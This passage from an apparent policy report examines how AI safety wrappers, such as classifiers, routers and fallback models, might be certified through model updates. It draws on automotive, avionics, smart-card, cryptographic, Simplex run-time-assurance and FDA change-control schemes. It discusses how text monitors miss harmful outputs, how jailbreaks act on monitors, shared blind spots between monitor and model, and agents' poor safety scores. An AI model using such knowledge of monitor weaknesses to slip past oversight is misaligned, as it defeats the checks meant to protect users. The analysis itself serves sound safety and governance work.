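As the classifier improves, a larger share of the remaining harm comes from the fallback model, because that model receives nearly all the dangerous requests. Anthropic states that Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5 and can't help a malicious user as much. That is reassuring, but for an existing approval the relevant comparison is between Opus 5 and Opus 4.8, which the announcement doesn't provide.

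Changing the fallback model can also change test scores attributed to Fable 5. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* reports that the testing company Artificial Analysis found that Fable 5 fell back to Opus 4.8 on roughly 8% of the tasks in its main index, mostly science questions, and counted those answers in the score. A certifier who used such a score would be relying partly on answers from a model that has since been replaced.

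Anthropic's August announcement doesn't mention a government test of the new biology classifier, and the company's June commitments don't clearly require one. Those commitments cover safeguards that Anthropic builds in response to significant jailbreaks or misuse, but it built this classifier to reduce false positives. Yet loosening a classifier is more likely to let harmful requests through than tightening one, which is what Anthropic did in June.

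## How do other industries approve a part before the whole product is known?

The US government's approval of Fable 5 covered one wrapper around one model. Makers of cars, aircraft and bank cards can't assess every part for just one product, because the same chip or operating system may go into many products, some of which nobody has designed yet. They assess the part first and the product later. Putting the part into a product always takes more work, and the amount varies a good deal between industries.

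### Assumptions about an unknown car

In ISO 26262, the international safety standard for electronic systems in cars, the term for such a part is a "safety element out of context". Xefracert's *SEooC* defines it as hardware or software that a company develops without a specific vehicle system in mind. Car makers normally use the hazards of a particular system to work out how dependable each part has to be, on a scale from A to D. A supplier without a customer can't do this, so it has to assume the hazards.

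The supplier records these assumptions. According to Intertek's *Exploring Safety Elements out of Context* (2026), they cover what the supplier expects from the rest of the vehicle, such as timing and other safety mechanisms, and from the part's surroundings, such as its electrical connections. The supplier then analyses how the part could fail and validates it under the assumed conditions. The supplier sends the car maker the part with a safety manual that explains how to integrate, configure and test it.

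Suppose a supplier builds a camera unit that sounds a warning when a driver drifts out of lane. The supplier assumes the driver does all the steering, so a false alarm is only a nuisance. If a car maker then connects the unchanged unit to the steering, a false alarm could push the car into the next lane. The supplier's test results are still correct, but the unit may not be dependable enough for its new job. A wrapper is in much the same position when a developer puts a more capable model inside it.

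The car maker is supposed to notice this by checking every assumption in the manual. If one doesn't hold, either the vehicle system or the part has to change, and changing the part usually means more testing. Electronic Design's *Apply the ISO 26262 SEooC Model to Automotive Software* describes networking software that HCC Embedded sells as separately developed modules. When HCC tailors the modules for a customer, it needs new tests that match the new assumptions. The original safety work remains valid, but only for the original part under the original assumptions.

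### Full, partial and no credit

*Reusable Software Components* (2004), a voluntary guideline from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), sets out a scheme for software that aircraft makers want to reuse, such as operating systems and communication protocols. The FAA still lists it as active. Aircraft software has to meet a long list of objectives from an industry standard, DO-178B. For each objective, the component's developer states whether it claims full, partial or no credit, what it assumes, and what remains for the integrator, the company that builds the component into an aircraft system.

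A developer can claim full credit for an objective only if the integrator has nothing left to do for it. Otherwise the developer can claim only partial credit, even if it has fully described the remaining work. Credit also depends on the developer's assumptions, such as that the integrator will use the same compiler (the program that turns source code into machine instructions). An integrator who uses a different compiler loses the credit for every objective that relied on that assumption.

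The supplier of a text classifier could fill in a similar form. It could claim full credit for how accurately the classifier labels a fixed set of requests, but only partial credit for the miss rate on outputs, which someone has to measure again with each model. It could claim no credit for how often the model produces harmful output.

With aircraft components too, the integrator has to do much of the work. The developer usually can't test how the component behaves on the final computer, how much time and memory it needs there, or how it affects a pilot in flight. The integrator has to run these tests, confirm the developer's assumptions, and check whether any known faults in the component matter in the new aircraft.

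The FAA writes an acceptance letter for a component only after it has approved a first product that contains it. Later projects can use the component without another FAA review of its data, provided it is unchanged, stays within the limits in the letter and raises no new safety concerns. The letter must still emphasise that acceptance in one project is not approval in any other.

If anyone changes the component, the letter no longer applies. The companies involved have to work out what the change affects, repeat the relevant tests, and have the new version accepted as part of another project. The letter has no expiry date, but a safety order about one system that contains the component may end the component's reusable status everywhere. The developer therefore has to keep a list of all its customers, and those customers have to report problems in service.

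Aircraft makers also run several functions, such as displays and fuel management, on one shared computer, an arrangement called integrated modular avionics. The FAA's *Software & Airborne Electronic Hardware* lists a separate circular for it, based on the industry guideline DO-297. Under DO-297, companies can seek acceptance in stages: for the computing module, for each application, for the combined system, and finally for its installation in the aircraft. The written assumptions limit how each module may be used, and the integrator checks that the applications stay within those limits.

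This saves work because the computer gives each application separate memory and a guaranteed share of processing time, so engineers can replace one without retesting all the others from scratch. After a change, the changed piece and whatever depends on it must be accepted again. Developers can't separate a wrapper from its model in this way, because the wrapper has to judge what the model writes.

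### A bank card from chip to certificate

A bank card usually combines one company's chip with another's software. Laboratories evaluate the two in sequence under Common Criteria, an international standard for assessing security products. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Composite product evaluation for Smart Cards and similar devices* (2018), guidance from European certification bodies, sets out the method. The Library's *Composite product evaluation and certification* (2024) adapts it to a newer edition of the standard. ENISA's *Composite product evaluation for smart cards and similar devices for CC3.1* (2024) lists the method among the documents for the EU's certification scheme.

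Suppose a chip maker finishes a security chip before anyone has written software for it. A laboratory evaluates the chip alone. It checks the claims in the chip's security target, a document describing what the chip protects and how, and then attacks the chip. A certification body reviews the results and issues a certificate and a report.

The laboratory also writes a confidential extract from its findings for whoever evaluates the finished card. The extract describes the attacks the laboratory considered, what it tested and how well the chip's defences worked. Some attacks succeed unless the software adds its own defences, and the extract has to describe those attacks in enough detail for another laboratory to repeat them.

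A software company now writes a payment application. It receives the security target, the certification report and the chip's user guidance, but not the confidential extract. The company needs the guidance because some of the chip's protections work only if the software switches them on or configures them. For example, the guidance might include an instruction to run a sensitive calculation twice and compare the results, in case an attacker has disturbed the chip with a laser.

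Another company, the integrator, loads the software onto the chip and records the versions and settings. A second laboratory then evaluates the card using the following material.

| What the second laboratory receives | What it is for |
|---|---|
| The chip's security target | Checking that the card's claims don't contradict the chip's |
| The chip's user guidance | Finding out what the software has to do |
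| The chip's certification report | Confirming which version of the chip has a certificate |
| The first laboratory's confidential extract | Planning attacks on the card |
| Sample chips, on request | Running test software without the application's defences |
| The software company's design evidence | Checking that it followed the guidance or had a good reason not to |
| The integrator's configuration evidence | Checking that the card contains the right versions and settings |
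| Evidence on deliveries | Checking that the companies' handover procedures fit together |

The laboratory first compares the two security targets. In one of the guide's examples, the card needs RSA, a common encryption method, with 2,048-bit keys. The chip supports RSA with 1,024-bit and 2,048-bit keys, so it is suitable. The laboratory can leave out of the evaluation any of the chip's other encryption methods that the card doesn't use.

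The second laboratory tests the functions of the finished card, searches the whole card for vulnerabilities and tries to exploit them, but it doesn't repeat the functional tests of the chip. The whole card needs testing because the software may use the chip in a way that the first laboratory did not foresee. If the software already has its own certificate, the second laboratory can reuse some of those results, but it still has to carry out all the checks on the combination before the card can be certified.

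The first laboratory's extract can support new evaluations for only 18 months. An extract dated January 2025 is still valid if the second laboratory submits its attack results in May 2026. If the results arrive that September, someone has to reassess the chip first, normally with a fresh search for vulnerabilities. The card's certification body can require reassessment earlier if attack methods have improved substantially.

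The finished card's certificate depends on the chip's certificate. When the chip maker changes the chip, the chip's certification body assesses the change, and the card's certification body uses that assessment to decide how the change affects the card. If the second laboratory finds a fault in the chip, it reports the fault, and the certification bodies may reopen the chip's approval.

### Encryption modules and their expiry dates

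The certification of cryptographic modules comes closer to what a wrapper supplier would want. These modules are the hardware or software that encrypts data and manages keys, and US federal agencies may use only validated ones to protect sensitive information. An accredited laboratory tests the module against the FIPS 140-3 standard. The US standards agency NIST and its Canadian partner review the results and add the module to a public list. Companies can then build it into products that the laboratory has never seen.

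The module's certificate lists its exact version and the systems on which the laboratory tested it. NIST's *FIPS 140-3 Cryptographic Module Validation Program Management Manual* (2025) lets users move some software modules to another compatible system without a new test and affirm continued compliance themselves. But NIST "makes no statement as to the correct operation of the module" on the new system, and the user takes the risk. Modules that passed the stricter physical security tests don't have this option, and a user who modifies any module loses the validation.

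A laboratory can test an encryption module separately from the final product because there is a correct answer to compare its output with. A standard encryption method turns the same data and key into the same result regardless of what the data means, so it works the same way on a tax return as on a holiday photo. A safety classifier has to classify data by its meaning, so its accuracy depends on what kind of data the rest of the system sends it.

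The amount of retesting depends on the change. If a vendor only corrects its contact details, no tests are needed. If it changes code that has no effect on security, the laboratory confirms this and repeats the tests affected by the change. Adding an operating system to the tested list requires the full set of regression tests, which check that existing functions still work.

NIST also bases the amount of testing on how hardware devices on the same certificate differ. If two devices differ only in the capacity of their hard drives, the laboratory can rely on analysis. If they use different types of flash memory, it must run a small selection of tests, and if one has a hard disk and the other a solid-state drive, it must run the complete set. A wrapper scheme could use a similar scale for model updates. Duan found that quantisation rarely harmed probes, while fine-tuning often did. This is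 a start, but it covers only probes on two fairly small models.

A normal validation lasts five years, and an interim one, which involves less government oversight, lasts two. After that, NIST moves the module to a historical list, and each agency decides whether the risk of continuing to use it is acceptable. NIST can also move a module to the list earlier if it uses an encryption method that NIST no longer approves or contains another module on the list. NIST can revoke a validation too, for instance after someone discovers false information in the application or a security flaw in the module.

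All the certificates issued under one standard can expire together. NIST planned to move validations under the previous standard, FIPS 140-2, to the historical list after 21 September 2026, even for modules with no known faults.

Approvals for bank cards and encryption modules expire, while those for reusable car and aircraft parts don't, probably because attackers keep learning but the forces on an aircraft stay the same. A wrapper faces attackers too, so its certificate would need to expire even if the model never changed.

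### Ariane 5

On 4 June 1996, the first Ariane 5 rocket broke up about 40 seconds after its flight sequence began. *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (Lions, 1996) traced the loss to the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's orientation and movement. The system had worked well on Ariane 4, and its software was practically the same on both rockets.

The software converted a number related to horizontal speed into a 16-bit integer, which can't hold values above 32,767. Engineers had identified seven variables that could cause an error in such conversions. They protected four and left three unprotected, including this one, to keep the computer's workload below 80%. They reasoned that those three either had a physical limit or would stay well within the range.

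For this variable, that was true on Ariane 4. But Ariane 5 built up horizontal speed five times as fast, and about 37 seconds after the main engine ignited, the number became too large. The unit shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had failed the same way a fraction of a second earlier, because it ran identical software. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles as far as they would go, which made the rocket turn sharply and break apart.

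The calculation had no use at the time, because its purpose was to align the unit before lift-off. On Ariane 4, it continued for about 40 seconds into the flight so that the ground crew could quickly restart an interrupted countdown, which they had done once, in 1989. Ariane 5 had a different launch procedure and didn't need this, but the engineers kept the function so that the two rockets would have the same software.

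In assume-guarantee terms, the inertial system's guarantee held only if the number stayed within 16 bits. That assumption was false on Ariane 5, so the system's good record on Ariane 4 was no evidence of how it would perform. The specification didn't mention the limit, and the companies involved had agreed to leave Ariane 5's trajectory out of the unit's requirements, so the supplier had no reason to test the unit on that trajectory.

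A test of the whole system could still have exposed the error. The engineers had planned to include the real units in their simulations of the complete flight, but in 1992 they decided to use software models instead, partly because they considered the units fully qualified on their own. When investigators later ran the unit's software with the actual trajectory, it failed just as it had in flight.

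Lions recommended including trajectory data in specifications and tests, and looking for implicit assumptions in all flight software. This advice is harder to apply to a classifier, because its assumptions come largely from its training data. The Ariane engineers had at least considered the variable and decided not to protect it, but a classifier's developers may never have decided, or even noticed, that nearly all the harmful examples were short English prose.

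### What a wrapper could offer

The four schemes depend on a stable interface between the part and the product, a known range of operating conditions, and an integrator who has to check both. A text classifier has a stable interface, while an activation probe doesn't. A stable interface alone isn't enough. Ariane 5's inertial system was connected correctly and worked normally until a number became too large for it to handle.

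A new model can also do things that don't pass through the old interface. If it can produce images or run commands, for example, a text classifier may cover only part of what it does. A certificate could list the permitted kinds of output, and the company deploying the model could easily check the model against that list.

The operating range is a much bigger problem. The Ariane engineers could have calculated the highest value on the planned trajectory and compared it with the limit of 32,767. A card designer can check whether a bank card needs 2,048-bit keys. For a text classifier, the equivalent condition is that the new model's harmful outputs resemble those in the test set, and nobody has a reliable way to measure that.

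A certifier could state some limits in numbers. A maximum prompt length would have helped with the Gemini probes that did badly on long prompts. The certifier could also set a maximum score on a test of hacking ability, so that a much stronger model would automatically fall outside the certificate. These limits would help rule out unsuitable models, but a model could meet all of them and still word a harmful answer in a way that the classifier misses.

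Bank card evaluators can't list every future attack either, so they attack each finished card and let old results expire. This makes their scheme the most suitable one to copy for wrappers. The wrapper would take the place of the chip, which a laboratory evaluates first, and each new model would take the place of the software. One laboratory would test the classifier alone and give a second laboratory a confidential account of the attacks that worked or nearly worked. The second would run the classifier on harmful outputs from the new model and attack the two together.

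The equivalent of the sample chips is a model trained to answer every request, like the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. With such a model, the second laboratory could see what the wrapper stops on its own. Under this scheme, the laboratory would not have to repeat the basic tests of the classifier, but it would still have to repeat the attacks on the wrapper and model together, which probably take more skilled work.

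The wrapper would also need something like the chip's user guidance, setting requirements for the model. A software company can follow an instruction to run a calculation twice, and a laboratory can check by reading the code. A model developer can train a model not to answer in cipher, but can't guarantee that it never will. The laboratory would have to measure how often the model breaks the rule, and measure again after every update.

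Anthropic and OpenAI could take on the integrator's duties for their own products, since they build both the models and the wrappers. This would be much harder for a company that puts Meta's Llama Guard around an OpenAI model, because it can't inspect the model's training or obtain a version that doesn't refuse requests without OpenAI's help. Other industries share such information without making it public. The FAA allows developers to place source code in escrow, where the agency can inspect it, and chip makers release the confidential extract only to laboratories and certification bodies under secrecy agreements.

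Speed may be the hardest requirement to meet. sec-certs' *FIPS 140 MIP entry* records that one of Intel's cryptographic modules spent at least 341 days in NIST's validation queue, starting in June 2025, including 250 days before the review began. Anthropic replaced the cybersecurity and biology classifiers around Fable 5 within nine weeks of launch. At NIST's pace, a certificate for the original wrapper would arrive long after Anthropic had stopped using it. The certificate would cover the updated wrapper only if the certifier had approved those kinds of change in advance.

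## Can a certified monitor stand in for a system that cannot be certified?

Reusable parts for cars and bank cards need further work each time someone puts them into a new product. Control engineers avoid much of this work with a different design. They leave the complicated controller uncertified and add a simple, certified monitor, which switches control to a simple, certified backup before anything dangerous happens. If the monitor and backup are sound, developers can change the controller as often as they like. A wrapper supplier would want developers to have the same freedom to change the base model, and wrappers like Fable 5's have similar parts.

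### The Simplex architecture

Engineers call this design the Simplex architecture. *A Software Architecture for Dependable and Evolvable Industrial Computing Systems* (Sha, Rajkumar and Gagliardi, 1995) presented it as a way to upgrade industrial and defence systems while they run. The paper describes a factory that never adopted a proven improvement because the last attempt to change the control code had stopped production.

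Systems usually protect against failures by having several computers vote, but this makes upgrades harder. If engineers upgrade one computer out of three, the other two outvote it, however good the new software is. If they upgrade two and the new software has a bug, the system fails. Simplex instead lets one controller run and checks the results. In a demonstration, Sha and colleagues invited the audience to rewrite the software that balanced an upright pendulum, and even to add bugs. The changes could improve the balancing but not make it worse.

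Lui Sha later summed up the principle in the title of a 2001 paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. Crenshaw (2008), whose dissertation Sha supervised, describes the principle as a way to combine two algorithms so that the system has the safety of one and the features of the other.

*Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) uses sorting a list as an example. Bubble sort is slow, but simple enough to prove correct. Suppose a faster program is too complicated to prove correct. The system runs the fast program, prevents it from adding, deleting or altering items, and then checks that the list is in order, which takes a single pass. If the list is out of order or late, bubble sort sorts it instead. The final list is always correct, no matter who wrote the fast program.

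### The switching rule

A moving machine is harder to check because there may be no way to tell whether a single command is correct. The monitor therefore checks whether the backup could still recover after the command. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) explains this with the example of a car heading for a wall.

Suppose the car's brakes can slow it by 5 metres per second every second. From a speed of v metres per second, it needs v²/10 metres to stop. Ten times a second, the monitor and switch go through these steps:

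1. The monitor measures the car's speed and its distance from the wall.
2. It predicts what both will be 0.1 seconds later if the car follows the controller's command.
3. It calculates whether full braking from that point would stop the car before the wall.
4. If so, the switch passes the command on. If not, it discards the command and applies the brakes.

Now suppose the car is 45 metres from the wall and moving towards it at 20 metres per second, while a faulty controller keeps accelerating the car by 3 metres per second every second.

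| Check | Predicted speed | Predicted distance from wall | Distance needed to stop | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 20.3 m/s | 43.0 m | 41.2 m | Accelerate |
| Second | 20.6 m/s | 40.9 m | 42.4 m | Brake |

The brakes take over when the car is 43.0 metres from the wall and moving at 20.3 metres per second, and it stops about 1.8 metres short. The switch has to act this early because no backup could stop a car in time from one metre away at that speed, even though it hasn't hit anything yet.

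The calculation doesn't depend on how the controller works, so Hobbs and colleagues state that engineers don't have to verify the monitor and backup again when the controller changes. The equivalent claim for wrappers, that the wrapper will keep any future model safe, is justified in this case. The guarantee still depends on assumptions about the car, though not about the controller. If ice halves the braking, the car needs about 82 metres to stop and hits the wall.

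The US Air Force uses the same design on F-16s, with the pilot in the role of the uncertified controller. In May 2016, a student pilot passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g, and the aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The collision avoidance system predicted the crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

### The aircraft standard

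Engineers also call this approach run-time assurance. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021) sets requirements for it, mainly for unmanned aircraft. The designer defines bounds that the aircraft must never cross and a trigger threshold inside them, at which the backup takes over. The gap between the threshold and the bounds must be wide enough to allow for every delay from the sensor reading to the end of the recovery. ASTM permits upgrades to the uncertified function after the initial certification and aims to keep the resulting changes to the certificate to a minimum.

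In return, the certified parts have to meet a high standard. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain that the monitor, switch and backup need the same level of assurance that the uncertified function would have needed. If a faulty autopilot could cause a catastrophe, all three must meet the most demanding level. The designer also has to show that, at every operating point, some monitor can detect the problem and some backup can deal with it. If M is the set of situations that the monitors cover and R is the set that the backups cover, then

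coverage = M ∩ R,

and the designer must make sure that nobody uses the system outside this set.

### Protective layers in process plants

Chemical plants and refineries make a similar separation. An ordinary control system runs the process, and a safety instrumented system shuts the process down if a measurement crosses a limit. The safety system has its own sensors, logic unit and valves, and engineers assess it under the international standard IEC 61511. They can usually adjust the ordinary controls without reassessing the safety system, but they have to check whether the change creates new hazards or makes the safety system act more often.

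Suppose the ordinary controls keep a tank 60% full, and a separate protective layer uses a sensor to close the inlet valve at 90%. If the ordinary controls let the level rise too far once in 10 years, and the protective layer fails 1 time in 100, the tank overflows about once in 1,000 years. This is the same calculation as b × m for a wrapper.

The result depends on the two layers failing independently. Suppose they share a level sensor, and 10% of the control failures happen because that sensor sticks at 60%. The protective layer then fails every time the sensor sticks, so its overall failure rate is

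0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.01 = 0.109,

or 10.9%, and the tank overflows about once in 92 years. Separate sensors may not be enough either, since a technician could miscalibrate both in the same way. Assessors therefore look for anything that could disable both layers, including shared valves, power supplies, software and maintenance.

IEC 61511 grades protective functions from level 1, the lowest, to level 4. At level 1, a function that rarely has to act must fail less than 1 time in 10. On difficult cases, OpenAI's monitoring system for GPT-5.6 missed 5.2% in biology and 19.4% in cybersecurity, so, roughly compared, it would reach level 1 only for biology.

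### The same parts around an AI model

Fable 5's wrapper has a counterpart for each part of the F-16 system.

| Role | F-16 | Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertified controller | Pilot | Fable 5 |
| Monitor | Software that compares the recovery path with a terrain map | Classifiers |
| Switch | Transfer of control to the autopilot | Router |
| Backup | Roll level and pull up at 5 g | Claude Opus 5 |

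The backups differ much more than they appear to in the table. The F-16's backup is a single manoeuvre that engineers verified in advance. *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models* (2026) explains that a backup can do less than the main controller but must be simple and verified. Opus 5 is a large language model and is neither simple nor verified, so in a Simplex design it would need its own monitor and backup.

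A certificate for the classifiers and router would therefore also depend on the fallback model, and would lapse when the company changed that model, as Anthropic did in August. Under ASTM's coverage rule, a weak fallback could also limit what the certificate covers. If the classifiers reliably detect requests about malware and pathogens, but the fallback model is safe on pathogens and fraud and not on malware, the certificate could cover only pathogens.

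A fixed refusal message would be a better backup for this purpose because it is the same every time and its safety doesn't depend on a second model. But if the classifier blocks a harmless request, the user gets no answer instead of a weaker one. Stopping can also do damage if the model is acting as an agent. For example, it may have deleted a customer's old records but not yet saved the new ones. The F-16's designers had a similar problem, so they kept the system from taking over during landing or aerial refuelling.

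### Limits of the comparison

Sha and colleagues assume that engineers can observe the state of the machine. They define its safety margin as the shortest distance between normal operation and an accident, such as the distance to the edge of a cliff. There is no agreed unit for how close a paragraph comes to helping someone build a weapon. Anthropic uses "safety margin" to mean extra blocked requests, not a distance. A classifier's score can be badly wrong as a measure of that distance. For example, Kezins and colleagues' best classifier scored a harmful prompt close to zero.

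A precise boundary also keeps false alarms rare. One F-16 pilot warned that a single unnecessary pull-up would probably lead pilots to turn the system off. The designers therefore had test pilots fly towards the ground and pull up when they felt they had to, and used the results to make the system wait until the last 1.5 seconds. Without a boundary to measure, a developer usually has to let a given classifier block more harmless requests to make it miss fewer harmful ones.

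Physical systems also change gradually. A car can't gain 10 metres per second in a tenth of a second, so engineers can work out how far ahead the monitor has to predict. By contrast, a chemical recipe can become dangerous when the model adds one missing temperature.

Text has the advantage of having no momentum, so the wrapper can hold back a whole reply until the classifier has read it, much as Sha's system checks a sorted list before anyone uses it. But while a program can always determine whether a list is in order, Amer and colleagues proved that no program can determine for every piece of code whether it would do harm when run.

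Researchers who apply these ideas to AI agents run into the same difficulty. *ProbGuard* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts when an agent will probably reach an unsafe state, but an expert first has to define the unsafe states formally. *Semantic Quorum Assurance* (2026) proposes a check on changes that AI agents propose to cloud systems. The check can strictly enforce the approval procedure, but its assessment of what a change means is only probabilistic and depends on calibration. *Operational Hallucination and Safety Drift in AI Agents* (2026) calls the use of such safety designs for language models an open question.

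A jailbreak can also work directly on a monitor that reads text. ASTM requires another certified part to check unverified data before the monitor uses them. The data must be plausible (a compass heading must be between 0 and 360 degrees, for instance) and consistent with other measurements. With these checks, a car's monitor can cope even with a malicious controller, provided that the controller can't tamper with the sensors. But a text classifier has to read what the attacker or the model wrote, and it has no second sensor to compare the text with.

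The wrapper and the model may also fail on the same inputs, just as two layers of protection can fail together when they rely on the same stuck sensor. Sha and colleagues point out that running copies of the same software does not protect against design errors, and Ariane 5's backup unit failed for this reason. Anthropic's production classifiers are versions of Claude, so they may misunderstand the same unusual slang or code as the Claude model they monitor.

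A classifier from another company may have different weaknesses, but that alone doesn't make it reliable. Sha argued in a 2001 paper that a simple and reliable core matters more than how much the components differ, according to Foo's slides on the paper, *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*. A classifier built from a language model is hardly simple. Retesting the classifier on each new model's harmful outputs could reveal shared blind spots.

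### Spending caps and permitted tools

The design fits AI much better when the limit is a number or a list. Nagarajan and colleagues describe a German cargo drone project in which a monitor ends the flight if the aircraft leaves its permitted area, to keep it from flying over populated areas. The monitor checks the aircraft's position and doesn't have to assess how well the autopilot flies.

A spending cap does the same for an AI agent. Suppose an agent may spend $1,000 and has already spent $700. If it requests another $400, the payment system calculates a total of $1,100 and refuses. The total doesn't depend on which model made the request or how the request was worded. The backup is also simple, since the system only has to withhold the payment and tell a person. *Architectures for Building Agentic AI* (2025) describes supervisors of this kind, which enforce budgets and stopping rules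 and halt safely when data are missing or contradictory.

Bensalem and colleagues propose other narrow limits, such as maximum speeds for a robot, a list of permitted tools, and a maximum number of steps before the next check. In their example, a care robot has to visit three rooms. Its plan may be good when it sets out, but one of the rooms may be closed for a clinical procedure. A monitor that only reads the plan can't detect the closure, so another monitor has to check each room's current status.

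Even a spending cap can fail if engineers put the check in the wrong place. *Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (2026) describes two agents that share a budget of $100,000 and act independently. Suppose they have spent $90,000 and each requests $8,000 at the same moment. Each request fits within the remaining $10,000, but together they bring the total to $106,000. A single payment system that handles one request at a time would prevent this.

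A certificate for such a limit could remain valid through model updates, as long as every payment and tool call goes through the check. It would no longer hold if the company gave a new model a way to act without going through the check, such as a tool for running its own code on a machine with access to the company's bank account.

Narrow limits may be especially useful for agents. Bensalem and colleagues cite a benchmark of sixteen agents in which none scored above 60% for safety, and the agents scored much lower on what they did (30.4%) than on what they wrote (68.4%). But a spending cap limits only the amount, so an agent can still pay $200 to a fraudster. An agent allowed to send email can send a convincing scam. And if a chatbot only writes text, limits on payments or tools can't prevent harm from that text.

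## How do regulators approve changes in advance?

A spending cap can stay certified through a model update because it doesn't depend on what the model writes. A classifier needs retesting after an update, but a regulator doesn't have to review every retest. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve a set of changes to an AI medical device before the manufacturer makes them. Under UN Regulation 156, vehicle authorities instead approve a car maker's process for updating its software.

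### The FDA's change control plan

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA authorisation before making a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This is a heavy burden for AI software, which companies may want to retrain often. Since December 2022, US law has let a manufacturer submit a predetermined change control plan with its application. If the FDA authorises the device and the plan, the manufacturer can later make the planned changes without applying again. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the first plans appeared as early as 2020, before Congress explicitly authorised them.

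The FDA's current guidance, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the planned changes, the methods for making and testing them, and their likely impact. The 2024 edition recommends the same three parts and explains them in detail.

The description of modifications lists each planned change and the performance the manufacturer expects from it. The FDA wants only a few changes, each specific enough to test. The manufacturer also states how often it will make them, whether software will make them automatically, and whether every device will get the same version. The device must keep its intended use.

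In the modification protocol, the manufacturer describes how it will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release the update. It sets the pass marks beforehand and keeps the test data away from the developers. If the new version fails, the manufacturer has to record the failure and drop the change, unless it can trace the failure to something unrelated to the plan.

Each new version must meet the protocol's performance requirements when compared with both the previous version and the original. If each version were compared only with the previous one, a device could lose one percentage point of accuracy in each of ten updates and pass every time.

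The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, how the changes affect one another, and their combined effect. For example, a company might plan to make an alarm more sensitive and to let it work with a cheaper sensor. Either change may be harmless alone, but together they could cause many false alarms.

The guidance isn't binding, but an authorised plan has legal force. If a manufacturer departs from the plan, the device generally counts as "adulterated and misbranded", and the FDA can seize it or seek an injunction. Changing the plan itself usually requires a new submission.

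### Which updates a plan covers

Yesil Science's *FDA Approves Self-Updating Cancer Planning AI* (2026) reports on a real device of this kind, GE HealthCare's MIM Contour. The FDA's examples are hypothetical, but they show the limits of a plan more precisely.

One example is intensive care software that monitors a patient's heart rhythm, blood pressure and oxygen level, and sounds an alarm when the patient becomes unstable. The plan lets the manufacturer retrain the model to reduce false alarms, as long as its sensitivity (the share of unstable patients it detects) stays within a set margin of the original.

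The FDA leaves the numbers blank. Suppose the original sensitivity is 90% and the margin is 2 percentage points, so the manufacturer has to show that the new version detects more than 88% of unstable patients. In a test on 1,000 unstable patients, the new version detects 895, or 89.5%. The 95% lower bound is about 87.9%, so the update fails. With the same detection rate among 4,000 patients, the lower bound is about 88.7%, so the update passes. Because the size of the test can decide the outcome, a plan should set it in advance.

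Now suppose the retrained model can also predict instability before it begins, and its sensitivity and false alarm rate are as good as before. The manufacturer still needs a new submission to advertise this ability, because the plan contains no method for testing predictions. The other examples follow the same logic.

| Software | Covered by the plan | Needs a new submission |
|---|---|---|
| Patient monitor | Retraining to reduce false alarms | Predicting instability before it begins |
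| Skin lesion analysis | Use on phones whose cameras meet a minimum specification | Use with a heat-sensing camera, or by patients themselves |
| Ventilator settings | Retraining for patients with a particular condition | The same retraining, tested against a different reference standard |
| Feeding tube checks | Detecting more misplaced tubes, or reading images from more X-ray machines | Detecting collapsed lungs on the same X-rays |

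In the ventilator example, which is the strictest, the manufacturer makes a change that the plan allows but can't use the planned method for deciding the right answer, so the plan no longer covers the change. A plan for Anthropic's cybersecurity classifier could easily have this problem, because some of the right answers change when rivals release stronger models. The plan would have to specify how testers relabel their examples.

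### UN Regulation 156

In many countries, an authority must approve a new type of vehicle before the maker can sell it. The authority checks a sample vehicle's steering, brakes and other systems against technical rules, on the understanding that every later vehicle will match the sample. Software updates can make a vehicle differ from the sample after it is sold. Zastrow (2021), of the car maker Stellantis, explained that manufacturers wanted to add functions such as driver assistance to cars already on the road. The regulation on software updates is meant to ensure that a vehicle's software "is and stays compliant" with the approval.

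Under UNECE's *UN Regulation No 156* (2021), the authority audits the manufacturer's software update management system. The manufacturer must be able to identify every software version, find the vehicles that need an update, check that the update is compatible with them, and work out which other systems it affects. A certificate for the management system lasts at most three years.

The regulation also provides for an identification number, called an RXSWIN, for the software that matters to each approval. The X stands for the number of the UN regulation that covers the system, so steering software, which comes under Regulation 79, has R79SWIN. UL's *Software Update Management Systems According to UNECE R156* explains that an inspector can read the number from the vehicle and determine the approval status of the functions and control units concerned. The number has to change when an update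 leads to a new or extended approval, but it can stay the same after a minor correction.

For each update, the manufacturer has to work out whether the approval still holds. It checks whether the update changes anything in the documents behind the approval, invalidates the old test results, or adds or alters a function. A correction to the music player does none of these. But if an update lets the car steer itself at higher speeds, the old steering tests may no longer cover it, and the manufacturer has to go back to the authority.

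An equivalent number for wrappers would be useful, because users and auditors can't tell from the name "Fable 5" which classifiers and fallback model are running.

### Approving changes or approving a process

The FDA approves particular changes in advance, along with the tests each must pass. A vehicle authority instead approves the manufacturer's process for handling updates and relies on the manufacturer to recognise which updates affect an approval.

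The FDA's method works only for changes that someone can describe in advance. The vehicle method also covers unforeseen changes, since the manufacturer assesses an update after building it. But if the manufacturer wrongly concludes that an update doesn't matter, the authority may never review it. The FDA also has to trust the manufacturer to run the planned tests properly, because it doesn't intend to review changes again if they follow the plan.

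The two methods overlap somewhat. The FDA requires manufacturers to have a quality system, which is a set of procedures for designing and changing devices. For devices that need its strictest kind of approval, the FDA must reject a plan if the manufacturer's methods don't meet the requirements.

It is hard to find figures on how often manufacturers use change control plans, or evidence on how devices perform after several planned changes. The FDA says only that most of the submissions it has reviewed with such plans involve machine learning. But interest is spreading. According to RAPS's *IMDRF details key principles for regulators to adopt PCCPs*, an international forum of medical device regulators has finalised a document on how other agencies could adopt the plans, and the EU AI Act has a provision for changes determined in advance.

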